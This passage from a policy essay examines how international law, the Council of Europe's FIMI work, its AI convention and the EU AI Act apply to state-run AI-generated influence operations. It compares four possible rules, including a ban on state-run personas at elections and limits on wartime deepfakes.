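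The code was also poorly suited to addressing deception because its test was whether information harmed stability. A truthful report about a corrupt president might therefore have breached it, while a fabricated video that unsettled nobody would not have.

### What the UN's cyber talks left out

Diplomats at the UN have since agreed that covert influence is a problem, but they have not agreed on whether it is unlawful. In 2021, experts from 25 governments, including those of Russia, China and the United States, noted a "worrying increase" in states' malicious use of covert online information campaigns against other states, but they attached no legal conclusion to that observation.

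A larger working group, open to all UN members, adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. According to Gooden, the report notes the growth of generative AI and reaffirms that international law applies to states' use of digital technology. On law, it recommends that states keep talking, publish national positions and train officials. Gooden calls the report a neglected opportunity, because the group's tasks included promoting a common understanding of how the law applies. The group did not settle when disinformation becomes intervention or how the law of armed conflict treats deepfakes.

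This result is unsurprising because Russia has long wanted a new treaty, most Western governments do not, and the consensus rule lets either side block a sentence that helps the other.

The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work in 2026 and also decides by consensus. It has one thematic group on security challenges and one on helping states build their capacities. Negotiators dropped a proposed group on international law, so legal questions have to share time with other topics. Disinformation has no group of its own either.

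### The Council of Europe's feasibility study

In November 2025 the Council of Europe's ministers set up a committee with twelve elected member states, including France, Poland, Moldova and Britain, to examine whether a legal instrument against foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) was feasible. The committee met four times in under seven weeks, and its April 2026 study concluded that one was feasible.

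The Council of Europe expert committee's account of existing law is close to the strict reading. The committee wrote that influence activities are not prohibited intervention unless they reach a threshold of coercion "as traditionally interpreted". Many practices associated with FIMI may therefore fall outside the rule as lawyers now understand it. The committee added that governments were still discussing how the rule applies to digital activity, so its account is cautious and does not rule out the wider reading.

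They also wrote that, in many cases, the shortage of binding rules reflects a deliberate choice to protect freedom of expression by relying on guidance, coordination and regulation, and is not simply a gap. Anyone proposing a new rule therefore has to show that the gap it would fill does more harm than the rule would.

The committee split over whether to create new criminal offences. Some members opposed them because they feared for freedom of expression and thought new offences would duplicate existing treaties. Others thought that shared offences would make extradition and legal assistance easier, and gave as examples sabotage, corruption, cybercrime, money laundering, illicit campaign finance and organised crime. These are mostly crimes that accompany an influence operation. The examples did not include running a network of fake citizens or making a deepfake of a candidate. The committee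 agreed only that criminal law should be a last resort, and left the question to whoever drafts an instrument.

Members also disagreed about the instrument's form. A recommendation would take effect at once for all 46 member states, but it would not be binding and could not include other countries. A framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and leaves much of the detail to its parties, would bind the states that ratified it. It could also admit non-members and support a round-the-clock network of national contact points. Admitting non-members would be useful because many of the large platforms are based outside the member states.

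The study lists a broad range of possible contents, including a shared account of the threat, media literacy, checks on platforms' systemic risks, election safeguards, contact points, and guidance on publicly naming a culprit. That guidance might cover how much evidence a government needs and how to prevent politically motivated accusations.

Nothing on the list would forbid a member state's intelligence service from running an influence operation abroad. The experts were asked to help states defend themselves, and they mostly treated FIMI as something that comes from outside. Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, would be unlikely to join anyway. An instrument like this could help State B find State A's personas without making them any more unlawful.

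### The ministers' decision of May 2026

At a meeting of the Council of Europe's crime committee on 27 March, the official in charge of human rights and the rule of law said that the secretariat preferred a treaty in the form of a framework convention, in which any criminal provisions would be optional. The Council's *List of Decisions* (2026) also records that some delegations thought the experts had worked under time pressure.

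The foreign ministers met in Chișinău on 15 May and instructed the Secretary General, Alain Berset, to submit proposals for negotiating "an appropriate legal instrument, including a possible framework convention", according to the Council of Europe's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2026). The instruction did not commit any government to a treaty.

Governments then restated their differences at a crime committee meeting in June. According to Council of Europe minutes, Moldova supported a framework convention, while Germany wanted a recommendation and thought that drafting a convention was not justified at this stage. The German government accepts that some disinformation can be unlawful intervention under existing law, and it seems to want that rule applied more than it wants a new treaty.

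Kanstinger (2026) reported on 7 August that the instrument's form, its scope and the role of criminal law were all still undecided. A Council of Europe summary of Berset's speech to its parliamentary assembly is more definite, listing "work towards a Framework Convention" among the things ministers agreed in Chișinău. In November he named interference amplified by AI as one of the pressures on European peace, but the announcement of his remarks (Council of Europe, 2026) did not mention negotiations. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has started to negotiate a text.

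### What the AI convention and the AI Act add

The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators worked on it from June 2022 to March 2024, and ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (European Commission, 2025). The EU ratified it during the Chișinău session (CADE, *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*).

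Parties to the AI convention must take measures meant to ensure that AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also adopt transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content. These articles describe operations like State A's. But parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. An intelligence service would claim the national security exemption. That exemption rests on the understanding that the activities comply with international law, which again raises the question of whether the operation is coercive.

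The AI convention also suggests how long a FIMI treaty might take. Almost four years passed between the start of negotiations and the EU's ratification. If talks on FIMI began in January 2027 and went at the same speed, the EU would ratify the treaty at the end of 2030.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more precise duties, in its Article 50. Most have applied since 2 August 2026.

- Companies that supply AI systems which talk to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
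- Suppliers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.
- Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

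Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. These duties matter most for commercial operators. An advertising agency that fills websites with thousands of unreviewed AI-written news articles for European readers now has to label them, regardless of who the client is or whether the articles are true. A regulator would not need to establish that a foreign state was behind the agency.

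The AI Act does much less against State A itself. It covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, but it exempts uses that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. State A would invoke that exemption if it responded to the regulator at all. Its officers could also run a downloaded model and switch off the marking. Labels will mostly appear on content from people who obey the law, and voters may mistake an unlabelled fake for real content.

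### Four possible designs

Four kinds of new rule are worth comparing. They differ in how much of State A's operation they would reach.

| Design | Divisive posts | Fabricated video | False voting date | Call to support an invasion | Fakes during the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration on coercion | No | Only if governments agree to include it | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on state-run personas at elections | In the election period only | Yes, if personas spread it | Yes, if personas spread it | Only near an election | No |
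| Rule on deepfakes in war | No | No | No | No | The evacuation route; the surrender order depends on the wording |
| Cooperation and disclosure | Exposure and removal | Exposure and some labels | Fast correction | Exposure and removal | Very little |

### Joint declarations on what coercion means

A group of governments could declare which influence operations they regard as coercive. The African Union and the EU each took a similar step in 2024 by adopting a common position on international law in cyberspace. A declaration on elections might need only one rule, that a state breaches the principle of non-intervention if it covertly gives another country's voters false information about when, where or whether to vote.

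A joint declaration is the quickest option because it needs no ratification and no new institution. It would interpret a rule that already binds every state, including those that would never sign a treaty on influence operations. Those who read the rule strictly cite governments' silence since 2016 as evidence that governments accept such operations as lawful. A declaration by sixty or eighty governments would end that silence, at least for the conduct it named, and would make it easier for those governments to jointly accuse a state of running such an operation.

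A declaration would not settle the law by itself. It is evidence of what its signatories accept as law, and State A could answer that it does not accept the rules the declaration states. That answer would be harder to sustain if many governments from different regions signed and few objected, but it would remain fairly strong if only European governments signed.

The declaration could also backfire. If it named only the false voting date, State A's lawyers would argue that the signatories regard the fabricated video as lawful. Drafters usually address this problem by stating that the list is incomplete, which helps but makes the declaration less clear. Adding the video to the list would be harder, because governments would have to agree on what separates a covert fabrication from ordinary political dishonesty, and some would worry about restricting their own intelligence services.

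Authoritarian governments could respond with a much broader declaration of their own, but Iran's armed forces adopted their very broad view of election interference without a Western example to copy. A narrow text with wide support would at least give judges and other governments something to cite against such claims.

Governments' wish to keep a tactic available to themselves is a smaller obstacle to this prohibition than to the others. Few democracies would defend telling people to vote on the wrong day, so they would give up little by calling it unlawful.

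### A ban on state-run personas at elections

A treaty could forbid states from using automated accounts that pose as real people to address another country's voters during an election. The ban would apply whether the posts were true, false or opinion.

A persona ban is the only design that would directly prohibit the wrong in State A's first stage, which is lying about who is speaking. Nobody would have to judge whether a post is true, measure its effect or decide how much deception amounts to coercion. Real citizens would keep their right to speak, and a foreign government could still publish the same argument under its own name.

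The word "automated" would create a loophole, however. State A could have a clerk press a button to approve each post and then claim that a person runs the account. It would be better to define the breach by the use of a false identity, so that the rule covers paid human commenters as well as AI agents. But states would be less likely to accept this wider ban.

The drafters would have to define when an election begins. If the ban covered the 90 days before a vote, about fifteen of State A's eighteen months would fall outside it. The ban would still hinder State A, which spent those months gaining followers to use near the vote and would have to silence the network in the 90 days before it.

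The most common objection to such a ban is that compliance could not be verified. No inspector can count another state's fake accounts, and the EEAS could not attribute most of the incidents it recorded in 2025. But governments have accepted other rules that have no verification system, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the principle of non-intervention. Evidence of secret operations does emerge through platforms, AI companies, defectors and leaks. At present, such evidence often shows only that State A behaved badly. Under the ban, State B could treat it as proof of a breach and take countermeasures.

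A sceptic can reply that democracies would obey the ban while their rivals cheated, but democracies also run covert influence campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos during the Covid pandemic to discredit China's vaccine. In 2020, Facebook removed a network in Africa that it linked to people associated with the French military. Governments that maintain such capabilities will hesitate to give them up, although the ban would not have covered either of these campaigns because neither was about an election.

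Supporters of a ban can say that governments would give up little by accepting one, because covert posts seem to change few minds. But the same evidence makes a ban seem less necessary. Their best answer is that the present evidence comes from rather crude operations, and that a ban is easier to negotiate before governments come to depend on the tool. A government that doubts these operations will become more effective has little reason to spend years on a treaty.

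A government could also abuse the treaty by calling every anonymous critic a foreign persona and citing the treaty to justify arrests. Drafters could make the ban bind only states and specify that it justifies no measure against a real person. That would remove the legal excuse, but a government could still arrest critics without one. The ban would also protect rigged elections, since a foreign service could not pose as a local citizen to reveal that officials had falsified the count. It would have to publish the evidence openly or give it to journalists.

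### A rule on deepfakes in war

Existing law leaves some harmful wartime lies uncovered, because the ban on perfidy applies only when someone is killed, injured or captured, and most rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks. A broad new rule would ban all publicly circulated deepfakes during armed conflict. A narrow one would forbid the parties to fake surrenders, ceasefires, protected organisations or safety information for civilians, whether or not anyone was hurt.

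The narrow version has a good case because it would protect signals that both sides need. Soldiers won't stop shooting unless they believe an offer of surrender, and families won't leave unless they believe an evacuation notice. Armies could also apply such a rule through their existing training, manuals and military courts. They could start by changing their own manuals, without waiting for a treaty.

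States have occasionally banned a weapon before it became common, as they did in 1995 with a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Deepfakes are a less promising candidate for such a ban because they are cheap, many people can make them and armies have already used them.

Commanders would object that deception often saves lives. If a fake order persuades a garrison to surrender without a battle, both sides benefit. The weaker side may also depend on tricks that the stronger side does not need. These are good arguments against the broad version, which would ban a video of a general giving a false order but leave the same order lawful over the radio. They don't work against the narrow version, because commanders can mislead an army without sending families along a false evacuation route.

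A sensible rule would therefore be defined by the subject of the lie and leave out the word "deepfake". The false evacuation route in stage four could be an ordinary text message, which a rule limited to realistic audio, images and video would not cover.

Any treaty would bind only its parties, and Israel, Iran and the United States are not parties even to the 1977 protocol. A state at war might also blame a false message on volunteers or a software error. These weaknesses affect most of the law of war, but a state can deny making a fake more easily than it can deny firing artillery. An obligation to correct false safety information as soon as a party learned of it would help, because it would apply no matter who had made the fake.

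### Cooperation and disclosure without a ban

Governments could leave the prohibitions unchanged and focus on finding operations quickly and telling the public about them. The Council of Europe's experts proposed something similar. This approach could include contact points for urgent requests, common rules for preserving evidence, searchable archives of political advertisements and labels on AI-generated content.

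Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* is a basis for discussion by a group of governments led by Luxembourg, Ukraine and Spain. Şimşek argues that AI lets people fabricate material quickly and cheaply, while detecting it and tracing its makers remain slow and expensive. In response, Şimşek proposes duties on platforms, rules that make the origin of content traceable, and education, among other measures. Criminal law would play a limited part, aimed at harms such as fraud, impersonation and electoral interference.

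Cooperation has a practical advantage over any ban. State B usually does not know at first who is behind the accounts, and a new ban would not solve that problem. A contact network could help find the 10,000 personas before anyone decides whether State A coerced anybody. It would also reach operations with no state behind them, such as one run by a marketing firm for an unknown client. Better evidence would also make the existing rules more useful, including a host state's duty to act once it knows of an unlawful operation.

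The obvious objection is that the agreement would not forbid anything. State A would replace the accounts it lost, and its officers would ignore the labelling rules without breaching an agreement it had not joined. Over time, governments might also start treating influence operations as a nuisance to manage, which would weaken the claim that some of them are unlawful. The agreement could avoid this by stating that it does not affect the parties' rights under international law.

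Disclosure rules can also be used for repression, as Russia's "foreign agent" labels were. The Council of Europe's experts warned that separate registers cast suspicion on foreign funding even when the law's wording is neutral, and that vague terms such as "political activities" can make ordinary civic work a crime. It is safer to put disclosure duties on advertisers and large platforms, which publish to millions, than on charities that receive a foreign grant.

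Information-sharing carries a similar risk, because a government could use the network to request data about its exiles. Contact points would need a right to refuse, and they should usually pass on technical evidence about accounts before names. These safeguards would slow the system. In election week, a one-day delay might be too long to stop the false voting date from spreading, so the parties could agree on a faster procedure for false information about how to vote, which officials can check within minutes.

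Cooperation would help least in stage four, because State B would be under attack, its allies would already be sharing intelligence, and State A would no longer care about exposure.

### Which rules governments could adopt first

The designs are compatible, and the Council of Europe's experts made the same point about the forms of instrument they considered. A declaration on false voting information and a network of contact points could go ahead at the same time. The declaration would identify the clearest breach, and the network would help to prove it. Neither depends on Russia's or China's consent.

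A ban on state-run personas would take longer. States can add protocols to a framework convention, so European governments could agree on cooperation first and return to a ban if AI operations became more effective. They would then have to apply the ban to their own services as well, which the plans in Strasbourg do not yet require.

The UN would be the natural place to negotiate a rule binding all states, but starting there is risky. Russia would probably bring its own information security proposals, and a compromise might protect governments from criticism more than it protected voters from deception. If governments publicly tried and failed to ban covert personas, State A could also cite the failure as evidence that no existing rule covers them.
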